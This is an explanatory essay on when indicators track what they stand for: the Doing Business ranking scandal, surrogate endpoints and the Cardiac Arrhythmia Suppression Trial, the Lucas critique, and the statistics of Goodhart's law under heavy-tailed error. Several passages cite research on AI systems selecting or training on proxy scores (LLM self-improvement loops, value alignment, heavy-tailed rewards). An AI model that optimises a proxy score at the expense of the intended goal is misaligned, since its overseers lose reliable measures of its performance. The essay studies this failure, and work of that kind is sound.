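### Doing Business and B-READY

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, first published in 2003, came to rank 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Its staff collected data on ten topics, including starting a company, getting electricity, paying taxes and enforcing contracts. They rescaled each measure so that the worst performance got 0 and the best 100, averaged the measures within each topic, then averaged the ten topics with equal weights. A faster electricity connection could therefore make up for weaker legal protection of lenders in the final score.

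The rank became a target for governments. In 2012, for instance, Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian government to move the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Because the ten topics are equally weighted, ten more points on one topic add only one point to the total. But where many countries have similar totals, one point can move a country up several places, so a government could benefit from small changes to the data.

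According to the World Bank, staff internally reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business* in June 2020, and the bank paused the next edition. Its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) made the matter public that August. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated and found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*.

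China scored 65.3 and ranked 78th in the 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report, much as in the year before, according to Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021). It would have ranked 85th if its data had not been changed. The investigators attributed the changes to pressure from the Bank's leadership. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) traces the pressure further back, to national governments.

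Donald Campbell would have called this corruption of the indicator, since the changes raised China's rank without making it any easier to run a company there. The composite score was only one cause. Staff can also alter the data for a single topic, but the overall rank gave governments one prominent number to care about.

The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* report in September 2021, saying that "trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital" (World Bank, 2021). Its successor, *Business Ready* (B-READY), first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores each one from 0 to 100 on three pillars: the quality of regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how efficiently the system works in practice. It also scores ten topics, but gives no overall score or ranking.

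B-READY still combines measures. Each pillar score is an average over ten topics, which fixes how much a gain in one topic makes up for a loss in another. The World Bank leaves out only the last step, combining the three pillars into one score, which would require deciding how much good regulation makes up for poor public services. A newspaper that wants a league table can still average the pillars, but it has to choose the weights itself.

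## When does an indicator track the property it stands for?

An indicator can leave out most of a situation and still track the property it stands for well. For example, the movement grade of the coma scale is a good guide to survival. How well an indicator tracks the property depends on how the dimensions it leaves out behave.

### One discarded dimension

Suppose an education ministry comparing many schools cares equally about mathematics (x₁) and science (x₂) but examines only mathematics, so that M = x₁ and G = x₁ + x₂. We choose units in which x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, and write s for the standard deviation of x₂ and r for the correlation between the two subjects.

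The *covariance* of two quantities is their correlation coefficient before the division by the standard deviations. The covariance of x₁ with itself is its variance (the square of its standard deviation), which is 1, and its covariance with x₂ is r × 1 × s. So the covariance of G and M is 1 + rs. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, which for G gives 1 + 2rs + s². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

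Corr(G, M) = (1 + rs) / √(1 + 2rs + s²)

| Schools' science results | s | r | Corr(G, M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 0 | none | 1 |
| Better where mathematics is better | 2 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| Unrelated to mathematics | 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Worse where mathematics is better | 2 | −0.8 | −0.45 |

M and G are defined the same way in all four rows. The correlation could fall from 0.91 to −0.45 even if the exam questions and what the ministry wants children to learn stayed the same.

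The perfect correlation in the top row is the most misleading. When all schools have the same science results, mathematics marks rank them exactly by their total learning. They would do so even if science counted ten times as much in G, or not at all, because adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation. Those data therefore contain no information about how well mathematics marks will track total learning once science results differ.

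If science varies less than mathematics (s below 1), the correlation can't fall below √(1 − s²), whatever r is. With s = 0.5, for example, it is at least about 0.87. The correlation is negative only when rs is below −1, which requires science to vary more than mathematics. As s becomes very large, the correlation approaches r, so the exam is only as good a guide to total learning as mathematics is to science.

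A minister who wants to use these figures for policy also needs to know how learning in science will respond to the policy, which the correlation between schools doesn't show. In the second row, schools that are one point better at mathematics have on average 1 + rs = 2.6 points more total learning, of which 1.6 are in science. Raising mathematics by a point need not produce the same gain. If schools raise it with a better textbook and leave science alone, total learning rises by 1. If they take hours from science and lose two points there, total learning falls by 1.

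### What holds the discarded dimensions in place

A *physical constraint* is the most reliable reason for a discarded dimension to stay fixed. If the Soviet nail factory has only one mould, the manager can't raise the count by making smaller nails. The size stays fixed even when the count is used for control, as long as the people being judged can't remove the constraint, for example by buying a second mould. But constraints don't always help. A school week has a fixed number of hours, so extra mathematics lessons have to replace something else.

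*Habits and professional norms* can have the same effect. Teachers may prepare good science lessons even though no exam covers them, because they see it as part of the job. Such a norm can withstand some pressure, but it becomes harder to follow once pay or jobs depend on mathematics marks, and new teachers may never learn it.

A *common cause* makes two dimensions rise and fall together without either affecting the other. Children whose parents read to them may do better in both mathematics and science. A policy that helps more parents read to their children would probably raise both marks, so the marks would stay correlated. Drilling the children in mathematics exam questions would raise their mathematics marks but not their science marks, because it would not change how much their parents read to them.

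Sometimes the dimension an indicator leaves out has stayed constant only because nobody had a reason to change it. Before 1971, for example, British companies had little reason to borrow money and redeposit it. This is the weakest protection, because rewarding people for raising the indicator can give them a reason.

Past data don't show whether a dimension can't move or nobody has tried to move it yet, because s is near zero in both cases. Finding out requires knowing something about the factory, school or bank.

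### Surrogate endpoints

Medical statisticians have studied in detail when it is safe to act on an indicator. A trial of whether a drug prevents deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner or more often, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this indicator a *surrogate endpoint* and the property it stands for (the outcome that matters) the *true endpoint*.

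Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. His main working criterion is

λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

Here λ is the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate history, learning the treatment must not change our estimate of the patient's risk. This resembles the definition of a sufficient statistic. The surrogate must also predict the true endpoint.

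It follows that if a treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged, it also leaves the true endpoint unchanged. Inferring a change in the endpoint from a change in the surrogate requires one more assumption, that the treatment's effects on risk don't cancel out.

In practice, the criterion requires that the treatment affect the true endpoint only through the surrogate. Two cancer drugs might shrink tumours equally often, but if one of them also poisons the patient, tumour size is not a valid surrogate for survival when comparing them. A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice suggested that a measure based on blood pressure might stand for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol.

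Prentice's criterion is hard to meet in breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to count "advanced" cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it excludes carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that an advanced cancer is equally dangerous in screened and unscreened women. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes it harder to meet the second.

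Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that qualify. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. He suggested that the benefit of reducing a risk factor may take a long time to appear and may never fully undo the earlier harm. If so, someone who has just reached a healthy reading doesn't have the same risk as someone who always had one.

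### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin too early in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. It was plausible that suppressing the beats would prevent sudden deaths, because they can develop into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A weak heart didn't seem to explain the link between the beats and death, because irregular beats and poor pumping each predicted death independently.

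The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested this reasoning. Its 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour.

According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find those whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial thus included only people in whom a drug had been shown to improve the indicator.

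In April 1989 the board monitoring the trial's safety reviewed the interim data. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the board found, "to its surprise", that the drugs were doing harm. The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the following final totals after an average of ten months.

| Deaths | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
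|---|---|---|
| From irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.4 times as likely to die. The excess deaths included some from irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators couldn't explain the mechanism. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part of the trial early too, in August 1991, because too many patients were dying.

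A study without a placebo group could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. Among 2,951 patients in CAST and its continuation, those whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than those whose beats were hard to suppress. After adjustment for differences such as age and earlier heart failure, the risk was still 34% lower. Hearts that respond easily to the drugs are probably healthier to begin with, but a doctor who compared only these two groups would have concluded that suppression saves lives.

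Nobody gamed the indicator in CAST. The patients could not have faked their heartbeats, and the doctors couldn't favour one group because they didn't know who was getting which treatment. Money may have mattered earlier, however. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an argument by Holman, who regards the history of these drugs as a case of massive bias from industry sponsorship. If he is right, commercial interests help explain why so many doctors trusted the indicator, but not why patients died when it improved.

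Evidence against using an indicator has limits, as evidence for it does. CAST tested particular drugs in particular patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors later extended its result to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* calls it a *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the true endpoint, yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. The signs of the first two effects are therefore not enough to predict the sign of the treatment's overall effect on the true endpoint.

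In a simple linear model, a treatment raises the surrogate by a, each unit of the surrogate raises the true endpoint by b, and the treatment also has an effect c that bypasses the surrogate. The total effect is

ab + c

Even if a and b are both positive, the total is negative whenever c is below −ab. We can estimate a range for the bypassing effect from the death counts in CAST, assuming that suppression itself did no harm. About 35 in every 1,000 patients died on placebo and 83 on the drugs. If suppression prevented no deaths, the drugs caused 48 extra deaths per 1,000 by other paths. If it prevented all 35, they caused 83.

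The paradox can arise in three ways, one of which is a bypassing effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* takes these three ways from the work of the statistician VanderWeele and turns them into questions to ask about any proposed surrogate.

A treatment might harm the patient by a path that bypasses the surrogate. Prentice's criterion addresses this danger, and CAST is usually read as an example of it.

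A surrogate can predict an outcome because something else causes both. If damaged heart muscle produced extra beats and also killed patients, the beats would predict death, but suppressing them wouldn't repair the muscle. A common cause also makes Prentice's criterion hard to check. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value isn't the same as setting that value by experiment. Patients with few extra beats on a drug include people with damaged hearts whose extra beats the drug has suppressed, while those with few extra beats on placebo tend to have healthier hearts. If the two groups died at the same rate, the drug might have no direct effect on survival, or it might have a direct benefit that offsets the greater heart damage in the drug group.

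A treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters. For example, a treatment might work entirely through the surrogate, but patients might fall into two equally large groups, with the treatment changing the surrogate only in the first and the surrogate affecting the outcome only in the second. The treatment would then change the average surrogate without changing the outcome in either group.

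| | Change in surrogate from treatment | Days of life per point of surrogate | Effect of treatment, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Group B | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | −3 |

On average, the treatment raises the surrogate by one point and each added point lengthens life by a day, but the treatment shortens every patient's life by three days. It affects survival only through the surrogate. The example therefore also meets the requirement of *causal necessity*, which says that a treatment can affect the outcome only in people whose surrogate it affects. *Informed decision‐making* attributes this requirement to Frangakis and Rubin.

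Some sets of conditions do rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) states three that together are enough:

1. Patients with higher surrogate values have better outcomes.
2. The treatment shifts the surrogate upwards, so that at least as many treated as untreated patients exceed any given value.
3. At the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

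The proof is short. Write q₁(s) for the chance of a good outcome among treated patients with surrogate value s, and q₀(s) for the same chance among untreated patients. Then

average of q₁ over the treated ≥ average of q₀ over the treated ≥ average of q₀ over the untreated

Condition 3 implies the left-hand inequality. Conditions 1 and 2 imply the right-hand one, because the treated group has higher surrogate values than the untreated group, and higher values go with better outcomes. The treated group therefore does at least as well overall as the untreated group.

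In CAST, selecting responders met condition 2, and doctors had good evidence for condition 1. If both held, condition 3 must have failed, because the outcome was worse. But checking condition 3 required counting deaths among people taking the drugs, and a surrogate is meant to avoid waiting for those deaths.

### The Lucas critique

Economists call a similar problem the *Lucas critique*. Governments in the 1970s used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. The models contained fixed numbers, estimated from past data, for how much households spend out of their income or how much firms invest when taxes fall. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these numbers reflect decisions people made based on what they expected under the policies of the time. A new policy changes what people can sensibly expect, so it changes the numbers too.

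His best-known example is the link between inflation and output. A firm sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell at once whether demand for the product has grown, which would make it worth producing more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. It guesses partly from past inflation. Over the whole economy, output then follows

output above trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

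If k = 0.5 and firms have long expected inflation of 2%, output is 1% above trend in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below trend in a year with none. Higher inflation therefore goes with higher output in the data. But if the government holds inflation at 4% permanently, firms come to expect 4%, and output returns to trend.

Expected inflation is the discarded dimension here. It barely changed in the past data, like science in the top row of the schools table, so actual inflation alone seemed to determine output. The policy then changed expected inflation, which cancelled the effect of actual inflation on output.

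Lucas also separated the parts of the relation that should hold when policy changes from those that shouldn't. The number k is the product of two others. One reflects technology and tastes, such as how easily firms can store goods, and he expected it to be reasonably stable. The other is the share of unexpected price variation that comes from differences between markets rather than from movements in the general price level. If the two sources have equal variance, the share is a half. If policy triples the variance of the general level, the share falls to a quarter, and surprise inflation raises output only half as much as before.

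A link can also become stronger under a new policy. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms would regard each change as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants a temporary tax credit, so that firms buy equipment sooner to get it. Lucas calculated that if the credit lasted a year on average and then disappeared for five, its introduction could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted. He thought the true figure was probably somewhat smaller, because his calculation assumed that firms adjust within a year.

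A model can still forecast well while policy stays roughly the same. Lucas accepted that the models of his day made good short-term forecasts, but denied that this was evidence that they could accurately predict the effects of new policies. He was more hopeful about predicting the effects of rules that the government announces and people understand, because economists can then work out what people will expect. He saw no way to predict the effects of unannounced, improvised decisions.

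Lucas's argument shows that such shifts can happen, but not that they are always large, so the size of any particular shift has to be measured. Keynesian economists, whose models he was criticising, tried to measure how far changes in policy had altered behaviour. They mostly sought other causes for the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

In both Lucas's examples and CAST, the intervention changed something that the indicator left out, even though only the firms in Lucas's examples respond to what they expect.

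### Evidence for acting on an indicator

A correlation in undisturbed data is good evidence that an indicator can predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. Extra heartbeats may still help a doctor recognise which heart attack patients are in danger, even though CAST refuted the belief that suppressing the beats with these drugs would make patients safer.

Acting on an indicator requires evidence from cases in which someone changed the indicator and then measured the property too. A single trial can provide this evidence for one treatment. With many trials, researchers can check whether the treatments that most improved the surrogate also most improved survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this relationship *trial-level surrogacy* and distinguishes it from the more familiar finding that patients with better surrogate values live longer.

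For example, suppose three drugs add 3, 6 and 9 months of life through their effect on the surrogate, but the side effects of each shorten life by 2 months. The net gains are 1, 4 and 7 months, so ranking the drugs by the surrogate still gives the right order. If the side effects instead cancel each drug's whole benefit, none of the drugs extends life, however much it improves the surrogate. In both cases, patients with better surrogate values could live longer, so data on individual patients alone might not distinguish the two.

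Knowing the mechanism helps too, but a plausible mechanism shows only one path from the indicator to the outcome. The doctors who suppressed extra beats had a reasonable account of how the beats could kill, but they lacked evidence that the drugs had no other important effects. Prentice thought that justifying a surrogate would typically require both data on the true endpoint and an understanding of the biology, and that evidence from one treatment might then extend to closely related ones. For example, a definition of advanced cancer that worked for one mammography programme might work for similar programmes.

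The same reasoning applies to the token budgets that Jensen Huang proposed for engineers. A company could give larger budgets to engineers chosen at random and count the useful changes each engineer makes. If those with larger budgets made more useful changes, that would be evidence for larger budgets at that company, but not for a leaderboard like Meta's.

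## Why does the link weaken when people or things are selected by the indicator?

Suppose a university admits the applicants with the highest exam scores, and none of them has inflated their score. The admitted students will still know less on average than their scores suggest, and under some conditions a higher cut-off produces a weaker intake.

### Four variants of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures of indicators by their cause.

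In the *regressional* variant, the indicator equals the property plus random error, so selecting for a high indicator also selects for a high error. An applicant with a top mark probably both knows a lot and guessed well.

In the *extremal* variant, selection picks cases outside the range in which people observed the link between indicator and property, and the link is different there. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a reading near its maximum goes with more damage than one would expect from the lower readings.

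In the *causal* variant, an intervention changes the link. A planner who builds many windmills where the wind is strongest slows the wind there. The arrhythmia trial also fits, since the drugs improved the heartbeat but harmed patients in other ways.

In the *adversarial* variant, other people with their own aims change the link. The usual example is a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras for the reward.

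Only the adversarial variant requires someone to react to the indicator. The causal variant requires an intervention, and the other two can arise from selection alone. The variants often occur together because people who want a high score can get one by making any of the other failures worse.

The usual statistical checks can miss an extremal failure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts how well each level of a treatment will work. The model is accurate on average, past treatment levels were assigned at random, and the analysts test the model on data they had set aside. Yet the level with the best prediction is worthless. The model makes its large errors where data are sparse, and choosing the highest prediction selects a level where the model is badly wrong. The data set aside come from the same source and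 are just as sparse there, so testing on them is unlikely to reveal the errors.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose M = G + error, where G and the error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. How much G should we expect from a candidate who scores 4?

G and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, so for any given total we should expect equal amounts of each. They add up to 4, so the expected value of each is 2. More generally,

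expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

If the error's variance were only a quarter of G's, a score of 4 would predict a G of 3.2. With equal variances, G has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71 among candidates who score 4.

If everyone who scored 4 takes a second, equally reliable exam, their average will be about 2, because their knowledge carries over but their luck doesn't. This is *regression to the mean*, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s when he compared the heights of parents and their adult children. An education ministry that rewards its top-scoring schools will therefore probably see their scores fall the next year, even if the reward has no effect.

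Selection still helps here, because a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected G of 2, compared with 1.5 for a score of 3. The university should keep admitting the highest scorers, but expect their average G to be only half their average score.

The shortfall grows with the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for AI programs that try several changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best, and it applies to other choices of this kind. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ the average number of standard deviations by which the best of K normal draws exceeds the mean. If the candidates have no error in common, then on average

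true advantage of the winner = h² × σ × κ

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

In the example above, h² is 0.5 and σ is 1.41. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.18 and an average G of 1.09. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58 and an average G of 2.29. With more candidates, the winner's G is higher on average, but the gap between its score and its G is also larger.

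Selecting by the indicator can do more harm when the alternative is to change nothing. Suppose that a proposed change would lower performance by 1 point, and that the test of it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The test shows a gain only if the error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53, so the change appears to add about half a point when it actually takes one away. If most proposals are harmful, a programme that adopts every apparent improvement may adopt many harmful ones.

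### Rare large errors

In the next example, G is still normal with variance 1, but a random 1% of the scores are 10 points too high, perhaps because of typing mistakes, and the rest are exactly right. This error has a variance of 0.99, almost the same as before, so the correlation between M and G is again 0.71.

| Cut-off | Average G with normal error | Average G with rare large errors | Share of those selected whose score is wrong |
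|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| M above 1 | 0.92 | 1.43 | 6% |
| M above 2 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 31% |
| M above 3 | 1.75 | 0.39 | 88% |
| M above 5 | 2.68 | about 0 | nearly 100% |

When errors are normally distributed, raising the cut-off always improves the selected group's average. When errors are occasionally very large, the average peaks at 1.72 with a cut-off of about 1.7, then falls sharply as the cut-off rises further.

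Among 100,000 candidates, about 1,000 have a wrong score, and practically all of these pass a cut-off of 3, whatever their G. Of the 99,000 with correct scores, only 134 have a G above 3. Those 134 have an average G of 3.28 and the 1,000 with wrong scores have an average of 0, so the average for everyone who passes is 0.39. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 removes more than 2,000 good candidates but hardly any of those with wrong scores.

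If the university takes the top 1%, their average G is 1.88 with normal error and about 0 with rare large errors. The correlation was 0.71 in both cases, so the university could not have predicted this difference from the correlation.

In this example, someone who plotted the scores would notice a separate cluster around 10 and could look into it. Selection would also start to work again at very high cut-offs, because no error exceeds 10. A score above 12 requires a wrong entry and a G above 2, and candidates who meet both conditions have an average G of 2.37. But if errors come in all sizes, the scores don't form a separate cluster, and if errors have no maximum, selection may never start to work again.

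### Heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are far more common in it than in a normal distribution. Formally, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. If the chance of exceeding x is instead proportional to 1/x³ (a *power law*), 51% of the values above 4 are also above 5.

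The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why this matters by comparing the ways a very high total can arise. Suppose G and the error add up to 8. If both are normal with variance 1, an even split of 4 and 4 is about 9 million times as likely as 8 and 0, because one very extreme value is much rarer than two fairly extreme ones. Now suppose the likelihood of a value x is proportional to e^(−√x), which has a heavy tail. The split of 8 and 0 is then about three times as likely as 4 and 4. With tails this heavy, an extreme total usually comes mainly from one of the two variables, and if the error has the heavier tail, it comes from the error.

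Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens as the cut-off rises without limit if G and the error are independent.

1. If the tail of the error is lighter than any exponential, as with a normal error, and G has no upper limit, the average G of those selected grows without limit.
2. If the error has a heavy tail (of a slightly restricted kind) and the tail of G is sufficiently lighter, the average G of those selected returns to the average of the whole population. "Sufficiently lighter" means that, for some p above 1, t^p × P(G > t) / P(error > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

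The second result is called "catastrophic Goodhart", though it is only as bad as choosing at random. How bad that is depends on the candidates. Choosing at random may be acceptable among qualified surgeons, but among chemical compounds it will almost never yield a working drug.

These results describe what happens in the limit, but real selection is made from a finite number of options. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated choosing the highest-scoring option from as many as 512. With normal error, more options always gave a better result. With Laplace error, whose tails are exactly exponential, the result levelled off. The study also used t-distributions, a family of bell-shaped curves in which a lower parameter means heavier tails. At parameters from 2.5 to 6, the true value of the chosen option eventually fell at all six correlations tested. A higher correlation shifted the fall and made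 it smaller, but didn't prevent it. At a parameter of 30, no fall appeared within 512 options. The tail of that distribution is technically heavy too, but 512 draws rarely reach the part that differs much from a normal curve.

### Weak, benign and strong failures

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also assumes that M = G + error, with independent error. It defines failure by the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring candidates. The paper calls Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation approaches 0 as the selected fraction shrinks, and *strong* if it turns negative.

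By this test, normal errors produce a weak and very slow failure. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.38 in the top 10% and 0.30 in the top 1%, but the average G of these groups rises from 0 to 1.24 to 1.88. The correlation falls because the people selected all have similar scores, so most of what still separates them is error. This is a problem for a university that wants to give a prize to its best new student, but not for one that only wants good students.

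If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, raising the cut-off increases the average G of those selected only up to a point. With an average error of 0.1, for example, the average G rises from 0.5 with no selection to 0.9 at a cut-off of 1, and stays there for every higher cut-off.

With a power-law error instead, the average G rises, then falls sharply and eventually returns to 0.5. Along the way, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative. When a power-law error has to exceed some value, it overshoots by an average amount proportional to that value. Suppose the cut-off is 4 and the overshoot averages two-thirds of the error required. A candidate with a G of 0 needs an error of at least 4 and overshoots by 2.67 on average, for a score of 6.67. A candidate with a G of 1 needs an error of only 3 and overshoots by 2, for a score of 6.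 The worse candidates among those who pass therefore tend to have higher scores.

For the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation in the whole population. For a correlation of 0.9 that fraction is about half of all candidates, and for 0.99 it is 14%. These figures assume a bounded G and a power-law error, so a university shouldn't apply them to its own exam. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave G a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error's, and set the error's standard deviation to 1/256 of G's, the reversal began only when about one candidate in 4 million was selected. If G has the heavier tail, the indicator works best when selection is strictest, because the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1.

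They also computed a case with a log-normal error, in which the average G rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if it is right, the second rise can't last. The log-normal distribution has a heavy tail and meets the conditions of the theorem by Kwa and colleagues, under which the average G returns to its starting level.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) changed the definitions to depend mainly on what happens to G as the cut-off rises.

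| Outcome | Correlation of M and G among those selected | Average G of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches 0 | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

The normal case was classified as weak in 2024 and is now classified as benign, which describes it better. The power-law case with a bounded G has moved from strong to weak, because the average G ends at 0.5 rather than 0. But the new weak category is very broad. It includes both the exponential error, which let selection raise G from 0.5 to 0.9, and the power-law error, which wiped out the whole gain.

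### When the error depends on the property

If the error is independent of G, selection by a cut-off can't make the average G lower than it was among all candidates. A candidate with property g passes a cut-off t if the error is at least t − g. A higher g requires a smaller error, so a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. A heavy-tailed error can still remove the whole benefit of selection.

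A small change to the typing mistakes can make the top scorers worse than average. Suppose the candidates are schools, and badly run schools also keep bad records. The 10-point mistakes still affect 1% of all schools, but now occur only at schools with a G below −1, roughly the worst sixth. The correlation between M and G is still 0.65, but schools with scores above 5 now have an average G of −1.53. A ministry that picked these schools as models would do much better choosing at random.

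In principle, the harm has no limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, so checking the average and variance would not show that the error and G are connected. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies with G, and the tail is thickest for the worst candidates. As the cut-off rises, the average G of those selected falls towards minus infinity.

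In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a strong failure, G is never below 0 and averages 1, and candidates with a small G tend to have large errors. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², a cut-off of 30 selects about one candidate in 900, and the average G of those selected is about 1/900. If it falls as 1/x³, their average G is about 1/27,000. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a lighter tail makes G fall faster, which is the opposite of what happens with independent errors. But with the lighter tail, the same cut-off also selects only about one candidate in 27,000. When the same share of candidates is selected, the average G is about the same in both cases, so the thickness of the tail makes almost no difference to a university with a fixed number of places in this example.

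When G and the error are both normal, dependence between them is much less dangerous. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. A high score m then predicts a G of

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, so the fraction is always positive and harder selection keeps raising G. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, a score of 4 predicts a G of −1. But a + c is also the covariance of M and G, so their correlation would have been negative in the whole population too. Anyone who checked it would have known in advance. In the example of the badly run schools, by contrast, the correlation was positive and the harm appeared only at the highest scores.

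With light tails, an indicator can even become worse when some of its errors disappear. Kwa and colleagues consider a normal G with variance 1 and a normal error with standard deviation 2. If the error is independent of G, candidates with scores above 5 have an average G of 1.16. If the error is removed for everyone whose G lies outside the range from −1 to 1, that average drops to 0.36, because the best candidates lose the positive errors that had put them above the cut-off, while the mediocre ones keep theirs. As the cut-off rises, the average tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the mediocre candidates with G near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still stands, since the average would grow without limit if the error were independent.

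Many critics of this line of work regard independence as its weakest assumption. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of a smile on a human-looking face, which is normally a sign of a happy person but would be no evidence of one in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people. This is an extremal failure, which random noise models poorly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case in which the error has an identifiable cause. A recommendation algorithm shows a user a series of items, and the user's taste shifts towards whatever they have already seen. The indicator is the satisfaction predicted by a test that underestimates how easily the user's taste shifts. Over 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, M and G had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a G of 56,539, but the setting with the highest M had a G of only 986. They don't present this as strong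 evidence about real systems, but it shows that a single wrong assumption in a test can produce the kind of error that makes the top scorer a bad choice, even when nobody is trying to beat the test.

Moderate selection limits the damage even when the relationship between error and property is unknown. Selecting the top 1% makes any type of candidate at most 100 times as common, so if one option in a million is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of those selected will be. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a similar limit in AI systems that generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. If n is limited and the scores have tails that are heavy but lighter than a power law, this method avoids the most severe failure that can occur when developers train a system on the same scores.

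### Detecting heavy tails in advance

Whether strict selection works depends on the type of error, but the errors that matter are too rare to show up in most samples. Suppose that one score in 10,000, at random, is 10 points too high and all the others are exact. The correlation between M and G is then 0.995. A university that thoroughly checks 1,000 candidates has a 90% chance of finding no errors and therefore seeing a perfect correlation. If it then selects the 100 highest scorers out of a million, nearly all of them will be there because their scores were wrong, and their average G will be about 0.

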